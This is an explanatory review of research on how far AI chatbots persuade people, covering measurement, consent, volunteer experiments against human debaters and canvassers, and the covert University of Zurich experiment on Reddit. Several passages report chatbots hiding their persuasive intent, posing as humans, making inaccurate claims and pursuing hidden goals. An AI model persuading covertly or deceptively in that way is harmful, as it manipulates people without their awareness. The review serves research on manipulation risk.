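# Measuring how far AI persuades people in real life when field experiments need consent

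## What a persuasion study measures and why the setting matters

Researchers who study AI persuasion measure how far conversations with AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models (programs that compose text in reply to text), change what people think or do. Political scientists, psychologists, AI companies and government institutes all work on this question, because an ability that helps a health campaign could equally help a fraudster or a foreign influence operation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay volunteers to talk to a chatbot and then ask for their opinions, which often change a good deal. It is harder to establish whether opinions change as much when people come across AI-written arguments in daily life, partly because the most realistic test would involve people who do not know they are in a study.

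### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons openly and leaves the listener free to reject them. Manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The paper treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

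Definitions of persuasion vary. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect, while Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, explicitly includes deception. Experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. By that definition, a chatbot that hides which side it is arguing for may be manipulating its user even if everything it says is true. This is covert persuasion, in which the target does not know that an AI is involved, or does not know that it is trying to persuade them.

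An opinion survey can show that someone moved from 40 to 50 on a scale, but not whether a sound argument or a trick moved them. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, whatever caused it.

### The persuasive effect

Studies usually measure persuasion by comparing two groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in average post-conversation opinion between people who talked to a persuasive chatbot and a control group who did not.

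Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Half then chat with a bot that argues for closure, and the other half with a bot that talks about cooking. Both groups average 50 before the chat. Afterwards, the first group averages 58 and the second 52. The persuasive effect is 6 points rather than 8, because the people who discussed only cooking also moved by 2, perhaps after a news story about exhaust fumes. An average effect of 6 could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in ten shifted by 60 points while the rest stayed put.

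Researchers also use percentage points for yes-or-no questions, where one point means one person in every hundred changing an answer. If 48% of the cooking group and 55% of the other group would vote for closure, the effect on the vote is 7 percentage points. The two uses are easy to confuse. A small shift in average agreement can move many people from no to yes, but only if they began near the dividing line.

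Effects measured in points are hard to compare between a 100-point scale and a five-step one, so many papers convert them into standard deviations, which measure how widely opinions are spread. If the standard deviation in the car example is 30 points, the effect is 6 divided by 30, or 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions had been less spread out, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the same 6-point effect would be 0.5 standard deviations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives results in both units. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point. By comparison, the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade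 voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

This arithmetic means little unless people are assigned to the groups at random. If the 2,000 had picked their own chatbot, the people who chose to discuss car-free streets would probably have liked the idea already. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so differences in their answers reflect the conversation's effect plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. Comparing the same people before and after can't replace random assignment, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without an argument in between. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had a chatbot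 argue against each participant's starting view unless that view was near the middle, and they warn that the raw change is not a clean estimate of persuasion.

The noise shrinks slowly as samples grow. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 30, the 95% confidence interval around the 6-point effect (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 3.4 to 8.6. With 100 per group, it would include zero. Estimating a 1-point effect to within 1 point would take nearly 7,000 people per group, though researchers can use fewer if they ask for opinions beforehand and adjust for them. Effects in ordinary life tend to be small, so measuring them takes large samples.

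The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so they measured the effect of persuasion against no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group slanted information cards to read, so they measured what a chatbot adds to such reading, which is a more demanding comparison.

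### How study conditions differ from ordinary life

Most of these experiments are survey experiments, in which researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, randomly assign them to a message or conversation, and question them within the same survey. This design is good at showing that the message or conversation caused a change in people's answers. Its weakness is ecological validity, or how closely the conditions resemble the situation the results are meant to describe. Some differences between the survey and that situation can make the measured effect too large, and others can make it too small.

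Payment for attention probably matters most. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments pay participants to receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it. Their results therefore overstate the effect on everyone a campaign tries to reach, because most of those people will never start the conversation. An advertisement offering a dollar for a chat reached 8,253 people, but only 73 conversations went beyond one message from the user. Chen and colleagues also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in a survey would survive in a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%.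 These are guesses about video, but they show that specialists disagree widely about how much of a survey effect would carry over.

Some paid participants are still inattentive, however. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87% of the participants who passed a standard attention check failed a stricter one hidden inside the task, and in 44.8% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. Inattention shrinks the measured effect, because people can't be persuaded by text they don't read. A conversation with a chatbot that waits for replies is harder to skim than a page of explanation, so in conversation studies the inflation from paid attention is probably larger than the shrinkage from inattention.

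Participants also know that someone is observing them. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) uses "Hawthorne effect" for changes in behaviour caused by this knowledge, and distinguishes it from social desirability bias, the tendency to give respectable answers. Either can inflate or shrink the measured effect of persuasion. A person who expects a researcher to read the chat may listen to an argument more patiently than usual, which inflates the effect, or may take care not to look gullible, which shrinks it. Social desirability bias inflates the effect only when the chatbot argues for the respectable side. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), an experiment during the 2024 US elections, provides one check. Public records showed that 28% of its participants had claimed to vote when they had not, and the measured effects were nearly identical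 for these people and those who reported accurately.

People may also guess which answer the researchers hope for and give it. This is called a demand effect, and it would inflate the result. The hoped-for answer is easy to guess when the same question comes before and after ten minutes of one-sided argument, but direct tests have found little sign of the effect. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results. Offering money for the expected answer made a difference in some of the experiments but not on average. A newer review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the potential impact is limited.

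Demand effects may look small in those tests only because participants are not paying attention, a suggestion that the statistician Andrew Gelman relayed in a 2019 blog post on inattentive survey participants. If so, the findings may not apply to a chatbot conversation that holds someone's attention for fifteen minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that changes still visible months later are hard to explain as attempts to please a researcher. This is persuasive for the part of the effect that lasted, but it leaves open how to interpret the larger part that faded.

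The size of the measured effect depends on when researchers ask. Most ask within minutes, which overstates the lasting change in opinion. In the experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues measured a rise in support for an immigration policy of about 13 percentage points straight after treatment and about 5 points five weeks later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 0–100 scale over five to ten months. An immediate measurement therefore overstates the effect a month later by a factor of about two and a half, and the effect five to ten months later by a factor of nearly seven. For a message that arrives the evening before an election, though, the immediate effect is the relevant one.

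In ordinary life a rival campaign, a newspaper or a sceptical friend may argue against a persuader. Nobody does so during the study, which inflates the effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose, and a later correction reversed the rise. But a survey experiment also leaves out conditions that could help a persuader. It usually consists of one short exchange with a stranger, whereas a real persuader may return every day or have earned the user's trust. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list as an open question whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If they do, a single session understates how far a chatbot could persuade someone who uses it for a long time.

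Research ethics also lowers the measured effect. Akbulut and colleagues hold that inflicting real harm on participants is indefensible, and in one condition they told the model not to deceive, which someone running a fraud would not do. Linch argues that the University of Zurich's unauthorized experiment on Reddit was a closer match for real misuse because its methods were unethical.

Finally, researchers have to measure behaviour separately from attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a chatbot's effects on the two can be uncorrelated, so a shift on a 0–100 attitude scale may overstate or understate what people go on to do.

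### Field experiments and the problem of consent

Researchers can avoid an artificial setting by running a field experiment, which assigns treatments at random while people go about their ordinary activities. People can then ignore the message, argue with it or hear the other side. They can also know that they are in an experiment. The participants in *How social media creators shape mass politics* knew from the outset that the researchers might ask them to follow certain creators, and 73% named the effect of creators on political attitudes as a likely purpose of the study.

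Secrecy raises the question of informed consent, which is agreement to take part after learning what a study involves and what the risks are. An ethics committee normally reviews how researchers will obtain this consent before research on people begins. People can consent to a study without knowing every detail of it. The participants of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave informed consent, but nobody told them whether their conversation partner was a human or an AI. Deception goes further and gives participants a false belief. For example, Chen and colleagues had one version of their chatbot introduce itself as another human participant. Researchers who withhold or misstate something usually owe participants a debriefing, an explanation afterwards of what they hid and why. Akbulut and colleagues, whose chatbots pursued a hidden goal, ended each session with a video, a written explanation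 and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood.

These safeguards interfere with measuring covert persuasion. Orchinik and Rand showed a random subset of their 3,208 participants a short warning that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. A candid consent form would contain much the same information. It might reduce persuasion less than a warning shown just before the conversation, particularly if people signed it weeks earlier, but researchers who used one could no longer be sure they were measuring the effect on people who don't suspect persuasion.

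This result seems to conflict with Mummolo and Peterson's, in which telling people the purpose of a study changed nothing. The results probably differ because the two disclosures concern different parties. Participants who know that the speaker has a motive have reason to distrust the message, but knowing what a researcher hopes to find gives them little. Orchinik and Rand designed their warning around the theory that people resist once they recognise an intent to persuade. Disclosing that the speaker is a machine appears to matter much less. Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that posed as a human and one that identified itself as an AI, although both argued openly for their side.

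So the fact that researchers most need to disclose is also the one that changes the result most when they disclose it. Withholding it avoids that change but denies people the chance to refuse. Debriefing tells people what happened, and may let them withdraw their data, but only after researchers have tried to persuade them. On a public forum, it may not reach people who read a comment and leave, because researchers have no way to contact them. Ethics committees can waive consent under certain conditions. Otherwise, researchers can ask people to agree to a study in general terms and reveal the persuasion at the end. This preserves some choice but makes the setting less realistic, because participants still know they are in a study.

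## Experiments with recruited volunteers: chatbots against debaters, canvassers and control groups

Most researchers have recruited people who know they are in a study. This makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, but it allows random assignment, a record of every message, and samples large enough to detect differences of a point or two. These experiments are the best evidence on how a chatbot can change the opinions of someone who is already paying attention.

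### Conversations and written messages

The largest set of experiments is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by a team from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team ran three survey experiments with UK adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In all, 42,357 people took part, but the paper's total is 76,977 because it counts some of them more than once. In the main conditions, each participant discussed a political question with one of 19 language models, which ranged from small open models that run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced. The team instructed the model to argue for one position from a politically balanced list of 707.

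Participants first read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model, and they were debriefed at the end. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

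Some participants read a 200-word message by the model instead of talking to it. A message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. Conversations were therefore about one and a half times as persuasive as messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their study was smaller and could have missed a difference of three points.

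Conversation may work better because of the quantity of text rather than the exchange itself, since nine minutes of discussion contain much more argument than 200 words. People often read comments on a public forum without replying, so the results for written messages are probably the better guide for them. The finding that 36% to 42% of the effect lasted a month comes only from people who talked to GPT-4o and answered a second survey.

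The team also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by randomly assigning the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Telling the models to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

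Personalization had a much smaller effect. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added 0.43 points on average. This weakens the common worry that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting what it knows about them. Training for persuasion had a larger effect. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would shift opinion most, then sent participants the reply it ranked highest. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and made a small one as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

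Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the chatbots' claims tended to be less accurate in the conditions that persuaded best. A language model with web access, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

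The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective settings could shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the outset. They doubt that these figures would hold in ordinary life, because it is unclear whether people would keep up long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey.

### Debaters and canvassers

Until recently, AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive. A 2023 analysis by Huang and Wang, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. It found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. The analysis is too old to be strong evidence about current chatbots.

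*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported a much harder test. Its four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, software matched each participant live with a human or an AI persuader for a typed conversation about one of ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

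The researchers recruited strong human opponents. Before the first experiment, they held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed to change others' minds, and they invited roughly the top tenth back. The first experiment also included 132 ordinary Prolific workers and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare. In the third experiment, the opponents were 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000.

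| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect against control (points on a 0–100 scale) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

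The AI's effect was about 13 points. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and even the most persuasive, a coached debater, reached only 9.9 points. The AI's lead was largest among people who initially opposed the position.

For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

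The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its speed and message length. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When held to about 51 words and 92 seconds, the AI tied with the coached debaters, the best-prepared humans in the study, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims persuaded more. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write.

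This kind of advantage depends on the setting. The chat software stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, so the human persuaders had to compose every message on the spot. People writing on a forum can spend hours on a comment and look things up, which should narrow the gap. The participants also didn't know their persuaders, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to persuaders whom an audience already knows and trusts. The effects of both the human persuaders and the AI faded substantially within months.

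### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. The researchers worked with a canvassing firm whose team had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked either to one of 18 canvassers from the firm or to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

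Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. A later version of the paper reports increases of 21.3 and 6.6 pence. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the amount that donors gave.

These sums are very small, and participants could give no more than £1, from a bonus the study had just paid them. In the firm's earlier work for the charity, 22,583 donors gave £824,297, or about £36.50 each. The canvassers in the experiment earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost the researchers about £23, and it brought in less than 7 pence of extra donations. The experiment fairly compares two persuaders under the same conditions, but it provides little evidence on whether an AI could persuade someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account. About four and a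 half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Opinions about candidates are usually harder to change than opinions about policies, because people have often held them for years and tie them to a party. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change these opinions around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans took part in the US presidential experiment and exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and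 factual. A related experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs.

The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do in studies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that even strong partisans shifted, and that about a third of the initial change remained at a follow-up weeks later. The models also made inaccurate claims despite explicit instructions to be truthful.

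Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which is one reason the effects might not recur in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The experiments could have understated or overstated the real effect. Orchinik and Rand found that a warning roughly halved attitude change, which suggests that a chatbot with a hidden purpose might have moved these voters further. But voters in a real campaign could also have ignored the chatbot altogether.

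The comparison with advertisements is indirect because the advertisement figures come from other studies with other participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a direct comparison in one of two experiments, which had 19,145 participants in total. The experiment randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, or an unrelated video. The chatbots raised the share of people supporting lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and the advocate's video raised it by 13.5. A technical fault spoiled the same comparison for the minimum wage, so the researchers used an advertising figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. On that basis, the chatbots moved 13.6% of people and the advertisement moved 5.9%.

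These effects look larger than those on a 0–100 scale partly because they count people who changed sides rather than average movement. The chatbots also had more time, typically producing 614 words over seven turns, far more than fits into a one-minute video. They persuaded a larger share of the people they reached, but perhaps not more people per minute of attention. A campaign can also show a video to people who would never answer a chatbot.

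Chen, Kalla and Le also tested an instruction telling chatbots to use facts and evidence, copied word for word from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They found no overall benefit, which complicates the account of why chatbots persuade. For GPT-4.1, the instruction reduced the effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Supplying more facts may help some models more than others, or it may matter less on the two familiar issues in this study than across several hundred.

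### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, give money or sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, from April 2026, reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. They could then sign it by entering their name and email address on a separate page, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. The AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. This is a mild form of covert persuasion, because participants had consented to the study and learned its purpose in a debriefing.

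The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They had less effect on donations. In the first experiment, participants gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition.

Attitude change did not predict behaviour. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, those that most increased support for the petition were no better at getting people to sign it (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let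 the model combine all the techniques.

The missing correlation is only weak evidence of no relationship, because the estimates rest on just 15 and 8 data points. A standard calculation gives confidence intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8. The estimates also compare strategies, not individuals, so they do not show that people who changed their minds were no more likely to sign. The researchers' explanation is that the AI was persuading one group and mobilizing another. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. If so, a study that measures only opinions could miss much of what a chatbot does for a campaign and overstate how many opponents it would persuade to act.

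Nearly all of these figures come from Britain and North America and concern politics, but Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India who made decisions about public policy, finance and health. An AI with a hidden goal could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between countries and between subjects, so a British result about pensions policy is weak evidence about investment advice in India. The model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success.

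### Knowing that the persuader is a machine

These experiments also differ in what participants knew about their conversation partner. Voters in Lin and colleagues' study expected to talk to an AI with an agenda, while participants in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study did not know what they were talking to. This matters because people may treat a machine differently from a person even when the words are the same.

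*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that isolate this difference. Participants debated questions of preference, such as whether morning or evening is the better time for exercise. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had first said. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino and Jung conclude that people saw little point in arguing with AI and were therefore more open to its case.

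If the same happens with politics, disclosed chatbots would be persuasive partly because people know they are talking to an AI, and experiments with them would overstate what a hidden one could achieve. People would take a covert AI on social media for a human and defend their views as they would against anyone else.

Other experiments, on beliefs that people hold more seriously, have found no such difference. They build on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. This was the best-known early result in the field, but *Science* has since attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan) summarizes the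 notice, which describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. The researchers reported the problems themselves and say that a corrected analysis gives results of similar size. *Science* was evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

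*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up with 955 people, found that the result did not depend on the messenger being an AI. Beliefs changed whether people saw their partner as a machine or as a person, as Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Chen, Kalla and others similarly found that posing as a human made no difference to their chatbot's effect.

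The subject matter may explain the disagreement. There is little evidence about the best time of day to exercise, so the outcome of a conversation about it could depend heavily on how hard people defend their preference. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, and a good rebuttal works whoever delivers it. Political questions fall somewhere between the two. People's beliefs about a chatbot can also make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT became less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased. An AI that people took for a human would avoid that suspicion.

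Tomaino and Jung's result also suggests a second possible reason why the slowed AI tied with the debaters: participants may have argued back more because it seemed more human. An AI that writes 294 words in under a second is easy to recognize, and when the researchers slowed it down, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 0–100 scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute the tie to the loss of information. That is probably most of the explanation, since ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned fell the furthest, by almost 12 points each. But slowing the AI changed both how much information it gave and how human it seemed, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

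People may resist a covert AI persuader more than a known chatbot because it seems human, but they may also resist it less because they don't suspect its motives. Experiments with recruited volunteers can measure each effect separately but can't show which is larger in ordinary life, where people can scroll past.

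## The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview: design and results

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit where people were free to ignore the AI's arguments. The researchers had language models write replies to users and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. They did not ask for the users' consent, and the users did not know that they were in an experiment or that an AI was arguing with them. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the main account of the results is an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy.

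### How the forum and its deltas work

Each discussion on r/changemyview begins when a user, the original poster, states a view and invites others to argue against it. Under the rules reproduced in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), posters must hold the view themselves, explain it in at least 500 characters, be open to changing it, and start answering replies within three hours. Direct replies to the post, called root-level comments, must challenge at least part of the view. Replies further down can agree with the view or respond to other commenters.

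When a comment changes a poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (∆) and explains what changed. A program confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard, as Tan, Niculae and colleagues describe in *Winning Arguments* (2016). Other users can award deltas too, but researchers usually focus on those from the original poster.

Posters change their minds fairly often, but they credit few of the comments they receive. Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, found that 47% of about 39,850 posts led to a delta. The 3,051 discussions in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) averaged 93 comments, and the original posters gave deltas to only 1.09% of those comments.

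### How the researchers produced the replies

The researchers registered their plan in advance and had approval from a university ethics committee. They first used a language model to screen out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, because at least one of their models had no later training data. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. They stratified the assignment by topic and readability, randomizing separately within groups of similar posts so that each condition received a similar mix.

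In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-style condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas.

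The models wrote 16 drafts for every post. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament, and the researchers posted the winner soon after the original post appeared. The experiment therefore tested a system for writing and selecting arguments, and its results may be better than any of the models would have achieved with a single draft.

The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. Their registered plan allowed this review to happen before or shortly after publication, so some users could have read a comment before anyone had checked it. Munger, a political scientist who runs online field experiments, quotes this part of the plan in the critique *do not worry about ethical implications*. If the reviewer objected to a comment, or if the comment revealed that an AI had written it, the researchers would delete it and drop the post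 from the study. Munger also quotes an instruction in which the researchers falsely told one of the models that the users had given informed consent.

### The delta rates

The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts by the time they wrote the abstract. They excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478, and calculated the share of AI comments that had received a delta. For the human baseline, they used root-level comments and counted one as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the replies beneath it.

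| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

Random assignment supports comparisons only among the three AI conditions. Personalized replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. If each condition had about 159 posts, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly −7 to 10 points, so the experiment cannot show whether personalization helps, harms or does nothing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, using a far larger sample of paid volunteers, found that personalization added very little, and the Zurich results are consistent with that.

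Community-style replies did about 8 points worse than generic ones, with an interval from about 0.5 to 15. Imitating the forum's style may not explain the gap, because the conditions also differed in which models wrote the drafts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalized drafts, while only the retrained GPT-4o wrote the community-style ones, so the tournament drew on less varied drafts in that condition. The forum's moderators made a related objection in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), arguing that using several models made the findings harder to trust. All the models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to what later systems could achieve.

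### The comparison with human commenters

The researchers' main claim is that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans. However, they did not randomly assign posts to receive either a human or an AI reply, so the two groups of comments could differ in many ways besides who wrote them.

One difference is timing, because the AI accounts routinely replied early. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The pattern also held for people commenting on the forum for the first time, so experienced debaters replying early don't fully explain it. The Zurich researchers say their results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment, but the abstract gives no figures for that analysis. Elapsed time is also an imperfect substitute for the order of replies, because a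 popular post can attract ten replies within minutes.

The AI and human commenters also differed in effort. The median AI comment was 226 words long and was chosen from 16 drafts. Human commenters can write as little as they like, and few would draft 16 replies to a stranger. Munger objects that the researchers did not control for this difference. The objection has some force, because the debaters in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments tied with an AI limited to human speed and length. However, for someone worried about automated influence campaigns, the ease of producing such comments is part of what makes AI persuasive and should count towards its effect.

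Some differences favoured the humans. They could choose discussions on subjects they knew well, while the AI had to answer whichever posts the researchers assigned.

The initial screening could have biased the comparison in either direction. The researchers removed posts about recent events from the AI's sample, but it is unclear from the abstract whether they also removed them from the human baseline. If they did not, the two rates cover different mixes of topics. People might hold firmer views on current political disputes, which would lower the human rate, or less firm views on news they have just heard, which would raise it. The researchers report consistent results across topics, which suggests that this bias was probably not large.

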